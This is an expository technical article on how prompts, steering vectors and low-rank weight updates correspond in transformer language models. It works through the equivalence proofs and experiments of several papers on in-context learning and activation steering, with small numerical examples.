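# How prompting, activation steering and low-rank fine-tuning correspond

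## Prompts, steering vectors and low-rank updates: what each one changes

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. They then adapt it, for instance to follow instructions, refuse some requests or solve mathematics problems. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a model by where they act. Prompting changes the input. Steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that training produced.

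Engineers use these methods for different purposes and usually study them separately, but under some conditions one method has exactly the same effect as another, and under others it has nearly the same effect. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to put several of them in a common form. It rewrote a number of fine-tuning methods as ways of adding a learned change to some of the model's internal vectors. Following that work and the later proofs requires a little notation.

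### One transformer block

Most language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of similar blocks. At each token position the model carries a vector h of d numbers up through the stack, and d is the model's width. This running vector is the residual stream. Each part of a block adds its output to the stream and leaves what was already there in place. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write one block, at position i, as two additions:

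h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ′ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between positions. It runs in several parallel units called heads. A head multiplies the current vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q = W_Q h. It multiplies the vector at each available position j by two other matrices to get a key, kⱼ = W_K hⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V hⱼ. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

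o = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d_k)

Here d_k is the dimension of each key vector. A position gets more weight when its key has a larger dot product with the query, and j ranges over only the current position and earlier ones. The block concatenates the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated MLP, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues write as W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026). The matrices W_g and W_u usually map h to a longer vector, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_d maps the result back to width d.

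The equations above omit a step that causes problems later. Many models rescale the stream before it enters attention or the MLP, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Many also lack biases, the constant vectors that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. The Llama-style models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) rescale the stream and lack biases.

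### The interventions

A hard prompt is ordinary text in the model's input. The model looks up a vector for each token in a frozen table, so the user can only choose the tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed this restriction by training a short sequence of vectors, called a soft prompt, that is used in place of token vectors. The rest of the model stays fixed. Every hard prompt is therefore a possible soft prompt, but most soft prompts don't correspond to any text.

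Prefix tuning places trained vectors among the keys and values of every layer. Junxian He and colleagues showed that this changes an attention head's output to (1 − λ)o + λp, where o is the output without the prefix, p is the output of attention to the prefix alone, and λ is the prefix's share of the attention weight. Both λ and p depend on the query, so the same prefix can change the output a lot at one token and hardly at all at the next.

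A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made such vectors without training. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream as the model processed a new text. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, instead trained one vector for the end of every layer and left all the original weights unchanged.

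An activation adapter also shifts an activation, but by an amount that may depend on the activation itself. *ReFT* (2024) defines such an intervention by a function, a set of token positions and a layer. One of its two versions replaces the activation h with h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + c), where W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices with only r rows and c is a trained vector of r numbers. W₁ compresses h to r numbers, and W₂ᵀ expands the result back to full width after c is added. If W₁ is zero, the shift is the constant W₂ᵀc, which is a steering vector.

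LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the weights. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a weight matrix W and train an addition BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows, and r is the rank of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, an engineer can add BA into W, which leaves the model as fast as before, and can subtract it again to recover the original. LoRA needs a weight matrix to act on and, as *ReFT* points out, the residual stream has none, so LoRA can reach the stream only through the matrices that write to it.

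The interventions also differ in how long they act. A prompt occupies its own positions and influences later tokens through attention and through the text the model has generated under its influence. A weight update acts at every position for as long as it stays in the weights. Many steering methods add the vector at every generated token, while Turner and colleagues add it at only some positions. Zhu and Zhu tried steering over a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout.

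Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on context. This is sensible practical advice, but the distinction isn't mathematical. An engineer can quickly subtract a LoRA update, and a steering vector applied at every token is as permanent as a weight change.

For a model of width 4,096, the sizes compare as follows.

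| Intervention | What it changes | Where it acts directly | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Input text | Its own positions | Only the tokens |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors | Its own positions | 4,096 per position |
| Steering vector | Activations at one layer | Positions the user chooses | 4,096 |
| Activation adapter, rank 1 | Activations at one layer | Positions the user chooses | 8,193 |
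| LoRA, rank 1 | One square weight matrix | Every position | 8,192 |
| Full fine-tuning | One square weight matrix | Every position | 16,777,216 |

A LoRA update of rank r has r times as many numbers as one of rank 1, so a rank-2,048 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many numbers as the matrix itself. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, so one steering vector per layer comes to 131,072 numbers. Its MLP matrices measure 14,336 by 4,096, or about 58.7 million numbers each, and a rank-1 update to one of them has 18,432.

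### Two identities

Suppose someone adds a vector r to the input of a weight matrix W. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so

W(h + r) = Wh + Wr

Adding a vector r to the input h of a weight matrix W gives W(h + r) = Wh + Wr. Since Wr does not depend on h, adding r before W is the same as adding the bias Wr after it, for every input. But a bias c added after W can be replaced by a shift before W only if some vector r satisfies Wr = c. When W maps 4,096 numbers to 14,336, as in the Llama MLP, most biases have no such r.

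When a user adds a vector r to the residual stream h in a real block, RMSNorm divides h + r by its size before the result reaches W. That size depends on h, so the same vector shifts W's input differently from token to token. The vector also continues along the residual stream into every later layer, an effect that a bias on W alone would not reproduce.

The match is cleaner at the end of the block. Adding a vector r to the stream there, at every position, is the same as adding r to the bias of the MLP's last matrix, because h̃ + (MLP(h̃) + r) equals (h̃ + MLP(h̃)) + r. This is why Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms". If the model has no biases, the engineer has to create one first. A vector that acts at only some positions has no equivalent bias, since a bias acts at all of them.

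Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, distinguish steering vectors from BitFit, which trains only a model's biases. They expect the two to train differently because BitFit's bias is usually added before the residual connection and the steering vector after it. In the block as written above, the order of these two additions cannot affect the output, but it can in a model that normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.

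The other identity concerns LoRA at rank 1, where the update is a column vector b times a row vector aᵀ:

(W + baᵀ)h = Wh + (a·h)b

Because a·h is a single number, the update adds the fixed vector b, scaled by how far the input points along a. It is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 3). The update adds (0, 3) when the input is (1, 5), (0, 6) when it is (2, 5), and nothing when it is (0, 5). At rank r the update is a sum of r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes LoRA in this form and interprets A as a set of detectors and B as the matching set of steering directions.

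If a·h has the same value s for every relevant input, the update always adds the constant vector sb, so LoRA is equivalent to steering. If a·h varies around s, replacing the update with sb leaves an error of (a·h − s)b, but the replacement can still be a decent approximation in practice. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) extracted a constant vector from a trained LoRA update and found that on early layers it matched the update's performance, although the vector's results varied more and it generalised worse.

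Adila and colleagues remark that one can view an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update with a single fixed direction. For a constant vector, this holds only under the condition on a·h, because a matrix always maps the zero vector to zero, whereas adding a constant moves it.

### Four grades of correspondence

Papers in this area use "equivalent" for claims of very different strength, which causes a lot of confusion. Four grades of equivalence are worth separating.

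- Pointwise equivalence means that two interventions give the same output for one given input, and the matching intervention may be different for the next input. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result of this grade when they replace a prompt with a rank-1 weight change that they compute afresh for each query token.
- Uniform equivalence means that one fixed intervention reproduces another on every input of a stated class. The bias identity is an example, since the same Wr serves for every h.
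- First-order equivalence means that two interventions agree up to errors that shrink with the square of the change. Adila and colleagues compare small shifts in a gated MLP's activations with small changes to its weights in this way.
- Behavioural equivalence means that two interventions give similar scores or answer probabilities on a test set, whatever happens inside the model. Sinii and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 87.22% of a set of school mathematics problems after full fine-tuning, and 87.22% with trained steering vectors.

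A pointwise result does not imply a uniform one, because it is easy to find a match for a single input. Multiplying any nonzero number x by x gives its square, but no single multiplier squares every number. Similarly, a proof that every query has its own matching weight change leaves open whether any single weight change would work for all queries. Someone who wants to delete the prompt and ship the modified model needs to know whether one would.

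A uniform match holds for changes of any size, but a first-order match is only guaranteed to be accurate for small ones. Halving a small change cuts the error to about a quarter, but the theorem puts no useful limit on the error when the change is large, which Adila and colleagues list as a limitation. Even a very small error can change which token the model outputs if two candidates have nearly equal scores, and all the text after that token may then differ.

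Matching behavioural results do not establish the other grades either. Sinii and colleagues tested two versions of Llama on 500 problems. Each failed on roughly 64 on average, but equal scores do not show that they failed on the same ones. The scores may also agree only on that test. When the same team trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on harder competition problems and tested it on the school problems, steering reached 45.24% and full fine-tuning 52.12%.

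Results differ in how much of the model they cover, as well as in their grade. Zhu and Zhu prove an exact match between a prompt token and a steering vector for the output of one attention head at one layer, with the surrounding activations held fixed. They leave open whether the equivalence holds for the full model.

### Why the mappings matter

These correspondences matter partly because they bear on a dispute about what is learned in alignment training, the later training that makes a model helpful and keeps it from giving harmful answers. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and later training only brings them out in a suitable form. If a prompt or a single vector can reproduce the effect of alignment training, that seems to support the hypothesis. How strongly it does so depends on how close the match is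 and whether a vector can add an ability or only expose one. Sinii and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that reasoning skills already exist in the base model, but they acknowledge that this relies on the working assumption that steering can amplify existing features and cannot create new ones.

The other reason is practical: developers and safety evaluators would like to know whether a small change to a model has bounded effects. The number of trained parameters is a poor guide. By training one vector per layer, Sinii and colleagues raised the base Llama-3.1-8B's score on the school problems from 1.08% to 70.36%. Part of that gain is probably due to format, since their scoring accepted only answers inside a particular marker, but training 131,072 parameters still greatly changed the behaviour of a model with 8 billion. A proved correspondence might be a better guide. If every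 small weight update had a matching prompt, a developer could learn what such updates can do by searching over prompts, without training any updates. This inference depends on the quality of the match, and a match that holds for only one input at a time would not support it.

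## Proofs that a prompt acts like a change to the weights

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After reading a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", it will often label the next one correctly, although its weights have not changed. Fine-tuning on the same reviews can teach the same task through gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the model's error on the examples fastest. The first proofs linking prompts to weights came from people who suspected that in-context learning is an implicit form of gradient descent.

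### Early proofs for linear attention

These proofs simplified attention by dropping the softmax. In linear attention, the weight on position j is just the dot product q·kⱼ, so the output for a query q is

Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q

The sum in brackets is a matrix that depends on the context but not on the query. It multiplies the query exactly as a weight matrix would, and each new token in the context adds one rank-1 term to it.

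von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used this fact to make a linear attention layer carry out a step of gradient descent. Take a model that predicts y = wx and starts at w = 0. One step on the squared error over N examples, with step size η, moves w to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.2, the new w is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A linear attention head with the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and 3 as the query computes 0.1 × (3×2 + 6×4), which is also 3.

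The team then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems and found that it learned this solution unaided. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Layers with weights partway between the trained and constructed weights also had the same loss. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

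In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied the same algebra to pretrained language models and described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". They removed the softmax for the derivation, but ran their experiments on ordinary GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On six classification tasks, they compared prompting with up to 32 examples to fine-tuning the key and value matrices for one pass on the same examples. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected about 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with roughly zero for random updates.

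The first of these measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because prompting was much better at the tasks than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The prompt must have fixed at least three quarters of the original errors, so it would probably have fixed most of the few that fine-tuning fixed, even if the two methods work differently.

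*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that an engineer can store a prompt in a linear-attention model and then delete the prompt. The prompt's contribution to the matrix above is a constant, so the engineer can compute it once and add it as a new bias. The match holds for every later input, provided that earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. Otherwise, the prompt's own keys and values would change with the input. Changing the existing attention weights cannot replace the bias, because if all the input vectors are zero, the layer outputs zero whatever those weights are, while the prompt's contribution remains.

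The conversion worked as expected from the proof. A 12-layer linear-attention model completed patterns from its prompt with 99.95% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 2.23% without the prompt and returned to 99.95% after conversion, still without the prompt. Exact conversion is impossible with softmax attention because no feature map of finite length reproduces the exponential. Chen and colleagues approximated the exponential in GPT-2 instead, and their added biases reduced the relative error in the output scores only from 16.56% to 9.17%.

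### The theorem for softmax attention

Dherin and colleagues kept the softmax and put the weight change in the MLP instead. Their proof hardly depends on how attention works. It requires only a layer that takes the context as input and outputs one vector for the current token, followed by a network that first multiplies this vector by a matrix W.

Let Y be the part of the context to remove. Suppose the attention layer outputs a when Y is absent and a + δA when Y is present. The difference δA is the context vector. With Y in place, the MLP begins by computing

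W(a + δA) = Wa + WδA

Without Y it computes only Wa. A change ΔW to the matrix makes up the difference if ΔW a = WδA, and one such change is

ΔW = (WδA)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying the weight change by a gives WδA, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. The rest of the MLP therefore receives the same input as before, so its output is also the same. The proof is exact for a context vector of any size and requires only that a is not zero.

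The patch has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a. Adding any matrix N with Na = 0 gives another patch that works. But every row of N is perpendicular to a, while every row of ΔW is a multiple of a, so the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) of ΔW + N is the squared norm of ΔW plus that of N. Dherin and colleagues' patch is therefore the unique smallest one, by this norm, that produces the right values at the MLP's first step.

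A small example shows both what the theorem achieves and where it stops. Let

W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0), δA = (0, 1)

With the context, the MLP receives W(1, 1) = (3, 1). The patch is the product of WδA = (2, 1) and aᵀ, which is [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. Adding it to W gives [[3, 2], [1, 1]], which maps a = (1, 0) to the same (3, 1) without the context.

The same patch fails for a second query with a = (0, 1) and the same δA. The context would produce W(0, 2) = (4, 2), but the patched matrix gives (2, 1), the same as the original matrix, because the new a is perpendicular to the old one and the patch has no effect on it. Adding a bias of (2, 1) instead of the patch works for both queries, turning (1, 0) into (3, 1) for the first and (2, 1) into (4, 2) for the second.

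Adding the two queries' patches gives [[2, 2], [1, 1]], which is correct for both queries. But for a third query with a = (1, 1) and the same δA, the summed patch adds (4, 2) where (2, 1) is needed.

So far δA has been the same for every query, which is the best case for a bias. In a real model it varies, because different queries give the context different shares of their attention. If the second query's context vector were (0, 3), the required correction would be (6, 3), and the bias of (2, 1) would be too small. A single bias is exact only if WδA is constant across queries, and a single weight change is exact only if WδA is a linear function of a. Softmax attention guarantees neither condition, although Dherin and colleagues also fit one fixed "thought patch" to many queries as an approximation.

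### Skip connections and modern blocks

A full transformer block has a skip connection, which adds the MLP's output to the residual stream. The patch corrects the MLP's output, but the stream still contains *a* instead of *a* + δA. Dherin and colleagues fix this by adding δA to the MLP's final bias. This added bias acts as a steering vector, so a prompt's effect on one token in one block is equivalent to a rank-1 weight change plus a steering vector, both specific to that token.

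The result extends to a whole model one block at a time. Once the first block's output is correct without the context, the second block receives the correct input, so the same argument applies to it and to each later block in turn. The original statement covered the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to any token position and any block, including blocks that normalise their inputs, with a separate patch for each position.

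Many current models have no biases, so the last step of this proof fails for them. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found substitutes. In a gated MLP, W_g and W_u each get their own rank-1 patch, computed from the vectors after RMSNorm has rescaled them. Some other parameter near the end of the block then has to supply the missing δA. Which one depends on the architecture:

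| Architecture | Parameter that supplies δA | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Final bias | Add δA |
| Llama, Falcon | Final MLP matrix, with input y | Add δA yᵀ / \|y\|² |
| Gemma | Scale vector of the last RMSNorm, which multiplies a vector u | Add δA / u, entry by entry |
| Mixtral (several expert MLPs with weights summing to S) | Output parameters of each active expert | Make each expert add δA / S |

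Goldwaser and colleagues' general theorem requires the first part of the MLP to be "input-controllable", which means a parameter change can offset any change in its input. The last part must be "output-controllable", which means a parameter change can add any desired vector to its output. Both parts must also receive nonzero activations.

These conditions can fail if a block ends in an RMSNorm with a fixed scale, because this limits the length of the MLP's contribution. For example, with four dimensions and a scale of 1 in each, every output has length 2, so changing the earlier weights can move the output by at most 4. No patch can then match a context vector of length 5. Goldwaser and colleagues say that no real-world architecture has this design.

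### Numerical checks

Dherin and colleagues tested the formulas on a 10-layer transformer they had trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They ran it once with the examples and once with the patches instead, and the outputs of the intermediate blocks agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Innocenti and Achour found a similarly close match in a 5-layer model. Since the theorem is exact, these tests mostly confirm that the algebra and code are right.

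The tests on real language models reveal more about practical limits. Goldwaser and colleagues gave Gemma 3 1B a short prompt for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and all the text generated so far, and recomputed the patches for every new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the prompted model every time. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed on only 87.5% of tokens.

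The errors came from the division in Gemma's row of the table. If an entry of u is 0.001 and the missing shift is 0.5, the scale has to change by 500, and rounding errors grow with it. A second version of the method put most of the correction into the final MLP matrix and restored full agreement. Falcon-7B, which has no RMSNorm at that point, matched in bfloat16 without this change.

In these comparisons, both models continued from the same text. When their next tokens differed, the researchers recorded the mismatch and made the patched model continue from the original model's token. The scores therefore measure agreement on one token at a time. A patch computed for one token and left in place would not reproduce the rest of the answer, because each new token changes the attention outputs.

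### Is prompting a form of fine-tuning?

The theorem does not support the conclusion that a model fine-tunes itself whenever it reads a prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that modern models "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context".

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that is used for every input, whereas the theorem gives a new patch for each token. Computing that patch requires already knowing what attention would output with the context present. The patch therefore describes the context's effect at that token but cannot be used to predict its effect at the next one.

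The proof also does not assume that the model has been trained. It holds for a transformer with random weights, which cannot do in-context learning in any useful sense. The same formula would offset any change δA to the MLP's input, whether or not it came from a prompt. The proof also works with a recurrent network in place of attention. Such networks are an older design that reads text one step at a time, and they are often poor at in-context learning. Because the result covers all these cases, it cannot by itself explain why trained transformers learn from examples.

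The patches also don't show where in the model the prompt has its effect. Goldwaser and colleagues note that patching the final layer alone could, in principle, reproduce the effect of the whole context. This caused numerical problems when they tried it, but spreading the correction over the last few layers was enough. They chose to spread it over all the layers partly because this keeps each patch small. They list as a limitation that the existence of such patches does not imply that the model runs this learning algorithm.

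Dherin and colleagues do offer a link to gradient descent. They add the context tokens one at a time and compute the patch after each, which gives a sequence of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each step then has the form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − h∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ), with Lᵢ(W) = trace(ΔᵢᵀW) and h = 1/|a|²

Here Δᵢ is the change in the patch at step i, divided by −h. The gradient of trace(ΔᵢᵀW) is Δᵢ, so the formula returns the change that went into it. Any sequence of matrices, even a random one, can be written this way. Dherin and colleagues concede that the form is an algebraic consequence of additive updates. Goldwaser and colleagues extend it to modern blocks and maintain that the updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements", but their loss is also built from the update it is meant to produce. In ordinary training, the loss instead measures how wrong the model's answers are, and the update is computed from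 the loss.

An experiment by Dherin and colleagues is better evidence. They trained a one-layer transformer on regression problems, then compared the patch after i examples with the weight change from fine-tuning the MLP matrix on the same i examples by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one example at a time. The test loss fell similarly under both, and the two weight changes pointed in very similar directions.

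The falling loss adds little, because the patched model's outputs by construction match those of the prompted model, which had been trained to improve with more examples. The similar directions are a real finding, since the theorem doesn't require them, but they come from a one-layer model trained specifically to do regression in context, with inputs of only two dimensions.

The theorem shows how to turn a prompt into a weight change, but not how to turn a given weight change into a prompt. Bounding the effects of small updates by searching over prompts would require the reverse conversion. Prompts can also produce only some patches, because δA has to be a change that some text can produce through attention, whereas a trained rank-1 update has no such restriction.

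### The dispute over pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the earlier papers conflated the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on examples in the input with the claim that ordinary language models, trained to predict text, actually do so. Constructions like that of von Oswald and colleagues and experiments on models trained only for regression support the first claim.

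The constructed weights also differ from those of real models. At the width of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in the real model. The constructed layer is also built for a fixed number of examples, whereas a language model can process prompts of different lengths.

Their main theoretical objection is that shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer, whereas gradient descent on a batch averages the examples' errors and so gives the same result in any order. SGD does depend on order, because it takes the examples in sequence. But when Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than SGD or Adam, another common training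 method.

They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. The overlap was consistently smaller than that between two prompted runs with the examples in different orders. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, which the prompted model could match with far fewer.

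This comparison is less decisive than the argument about order. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting, whereas Dai and colleagues made a single pass and updated only the key and value matrices. Shen and colleagues report that most pairs of fine-tuned models, taken from different stages and step sizes, overlapped little with each other, so a low overlap with the prompted model does not rule out every version of gradient descent. They also acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network where the learning might happen.

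The objection about order does not refute Dherin and colleagues' theorem, because the patch depends on the attention output and changes whenever a new order changes that output. But the theorem avoids the objection only because it is a weaker claim. Shen and colleagues count a training method as equivalent to in-context learning if the weights it produces from the examples give the right output for every test input. A patch that has to be recomputed for each token does not meet that definition, so the theorem does not answer their objection to the "implicit finetuning" reading of pretrained models.

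Shen and colleagues allow that the universal claim they attack may be too strong, and that a version restricted to certain tasks or numbers of examples would be more reasonable. Later work has made narrower claims of this kind. For instance, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, a variant of gradient descent that uses a measure of similarity between inputs.

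## Proofs that steering can copy a prompt inside attention

Dherin and colleagues' theorem takes the context vector as given. To compare a prompt with a steering vector, we need to look inside an attention head and see whether shifting an existing token's activation can have the same effect as adding a token.

### What one added token does

Let Z be the sum of a head's weights wⱼ for some query, so that its output is o = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ / Z. Now add a token with weight w_p and value v_p. The new output is

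o′ = (Zo + w_p v_p) / (Z + w_p) = (1 − s)o + s v_p, where s = w_p / (Z + w_p)

The added token takes a share s of the attention, and the share of every other token is multiplied by 1 − s. This is the one-token case of the formula that He and colleagues derived for prefixes. Subtracting o from the head's new output gives the head's context vector, s(v_p − o), which varies with the query because both s and o do.

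The old tokens keep their weights relative to one another, which later proofs use to show what a prefix cannot do. The share s is never exactly zero, so even a token whose value is zero changes the output, shrinking it to (1 − s)o. This fits with how *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies prefix tuning, as an extension of the network that, unlike LoRA, does not start from the original model.

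He and colleagues point out that a longer prefix resembles an activation adapter. With l prefix vectors, the output always moves towards a combination of the same l values, so l plays a similar role to the adapter's rank.

### Copying the token with a shift

Steering can only change tokens already in the context. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a condition explained below, changing one of them is enough to match the output that one head would give for one query with the prompt token present. The changed token has the combined attention weight of the original token and the prompt token, and its value is the weighted mean of their values.

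Suppose the context contains tokens A and B, and a user either adds a prompt token or steers B:

| | Token A | Token B | Prompt token | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | weight 1, value 0 | weight 1, value 2 | none | 1 |
| Prompt | weight 1, value 0 | weight 1, value 2 | weight 2, value 4 | 2.5 |
| Steer B | weight 1, value 0 | weight 3, value 10/3 | none | 2.5 |

The prompt token's share is 2/4, so the identity gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5. Steering raises B's weight to 1 + 2 = 3 and its value to (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/3 = 10/3, so the output is again (0 + 10)/4 = 2.5.

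For a single query, changing only B's value would be enough, since leaving its weight at 1 and raising its value to 5 would also give 2.5. But suppose another query gives A a weight of 3 and leaves the other weights as they were. The prompted output falls to 10/6, or about 1.67. Giving B a weight of 3 and a value of 10/3 still matches that output, but a weight of 1 and a value of 5 gives 1.25. Matching the weight and the value separately keeps the output right however much attention goes to A.

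### Why the theorem needs a null space

A steering vector can't set a token's weight and value independently, because the model computes both from the same activation. Adding r to the activation h_t of the steered token adds W_K r to its key and W_V r to its value. Zhu and Zhu therefore look for an r that satisfies two equations:

W_V r = [w_p / (w_t + w_p)] (v_p − v_t)

q·(W_K r) / √d_k = log[(w_t + w_p) / w_t]

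Moving h_t part of the way towards the prompt token's activation h_p solves the equation for the value. In the example, moving it two thirds of the way takes B's value from 2 to the required 10/3. But this raises B's weight only to 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, instead of the required 3, so the output would be about 2.05. The weight always falls short because a partial move produces a weight between those of the two tokens, and the target is their sum.

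The remaining weight has to come from a change that leaves the value alone. The null space of W_V is the set of vectors z for which W_V z = 0, so adding any of them to the activation has no effect on the value. If q·(W_K z) is not zero for at least one such z, some multiple c of it raises the weight to exactly the required level:

r = [w_p / (w_t + w_p)] (h_p − h_t) + cz

The theorem requires such a z to exist. This condition usually holds, because W_V maps the full width of the model to the much smaller dimension of one head. If the width is 4,096 and the head's values have 128 numbers, the null space of W_V has at least 3,968 dimensions. The construction fails if W_V is square and invertible, since its null space then contains only the zero vector, or if no direction in the null space affects the score for this query. A match may still exist in these cases, as the version of B with value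 5 suggests, because the two equations are sufficient but not necessary for equal outputs.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of r. If q·(W_K z) is close to zero for every z of moderate length, c has to be very large, and a shift of that size would probably disturb whatever else the model computes from that token.

### Which other queries keep the match

Zhu and Zhu build r for one query, but each later token has its own query. The match still holds for a new query if two quantities stay the same. The first is the ratio of the prompt token's weight to the steered token's original weight, which depends on the query's dot product with k_p − k_t. The second is the factor by which steering multiplies the steered token's weight, which depends on the query's dot product with W_K r.

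A new query therefore keeps an exact match if it differs from the original only in directions perpendicular to both of these vectors. If d_k is 128, such queries form a flat set of 126 or 127 dimensions. The result is stronger than a pointwise one because a single fixed shift works for every query in this set. Despite the set's high dimension, most changes to a query take it out of the set, because they have at least a small component along one of the excluded directions.

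For a query outside the set, the error is at most

D (2|k_p − k_t| + |W_K r|) ρ / (4√d_k)

where ρ is the query's distance from the set and D is the largest distance between any two of the original values. The bound is linear in ρ for a simple reason. Attention scores change in proportion to the movement of the query, and a token's share of attention is a logistic function of its score, with a slope of at most 1/4. The error also never exceeds D, because both outputs are weighted averages of the same values.

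In the example, suppose a new query doubles the prompt token's weight to 4 while the steered B keeps its weight of 3. The prompted output rises to 18/6 = 3 and the steered output stays at 2.5, so the error is 0.5. A sharper form of the bound in Zhu and Zhu's proof allows an error of up to 0.95.

### Longer prompts and more steered tokens

The construction extends to a prompt of several tokens and to a steering vector added at several positions. Adding the same r to every token in a group multiplies all their weights by the same factor and shifts their mean value by W_V r. Zhu and Zhu choose r so that the group's total weight becomes the combined weight of the group and the prompt, and its mean value becomes the weighted mean of the two. The same null-space condition applies.

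With more tokens, the match is harder to keep for other queries. All the prompt tokens and steered tokens have to keep their weights relative to one another, so a new query can't differ from the original along any of the differences between their keys. Each additional token rules out another direction unless its key differences already lie in the span of the excluded ones. Four prompt tokens and four steered tokens rule out up to eight directions, seven from key differences and one from the null-space vector. If the key differences span all d_k dimensions, the guarantee covers only the original query.

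This means steering at more positions doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt more faithfully. It also suggests that a long system prompt would be much harder than a single added word to copy with one vector, at least by this construction.

### What the theorem holds fixed

The proof for a single head assumes that the query and all the context activations are the same in the prompted and steered runs, apart from the added token and the shift. In a running model they soon differ, because an intervention that changes one layer's output also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers.

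The assumption suits a prompt token at the end of the input better than one at the beginning, because a token can affect the activations of later tokens but not earlier ones. A system prompt comes first, so it can affect everything after it. Zhu and Zhu's proofs also leave out RMSNorm and positional encoding, which gives attention information about the order of tokens.

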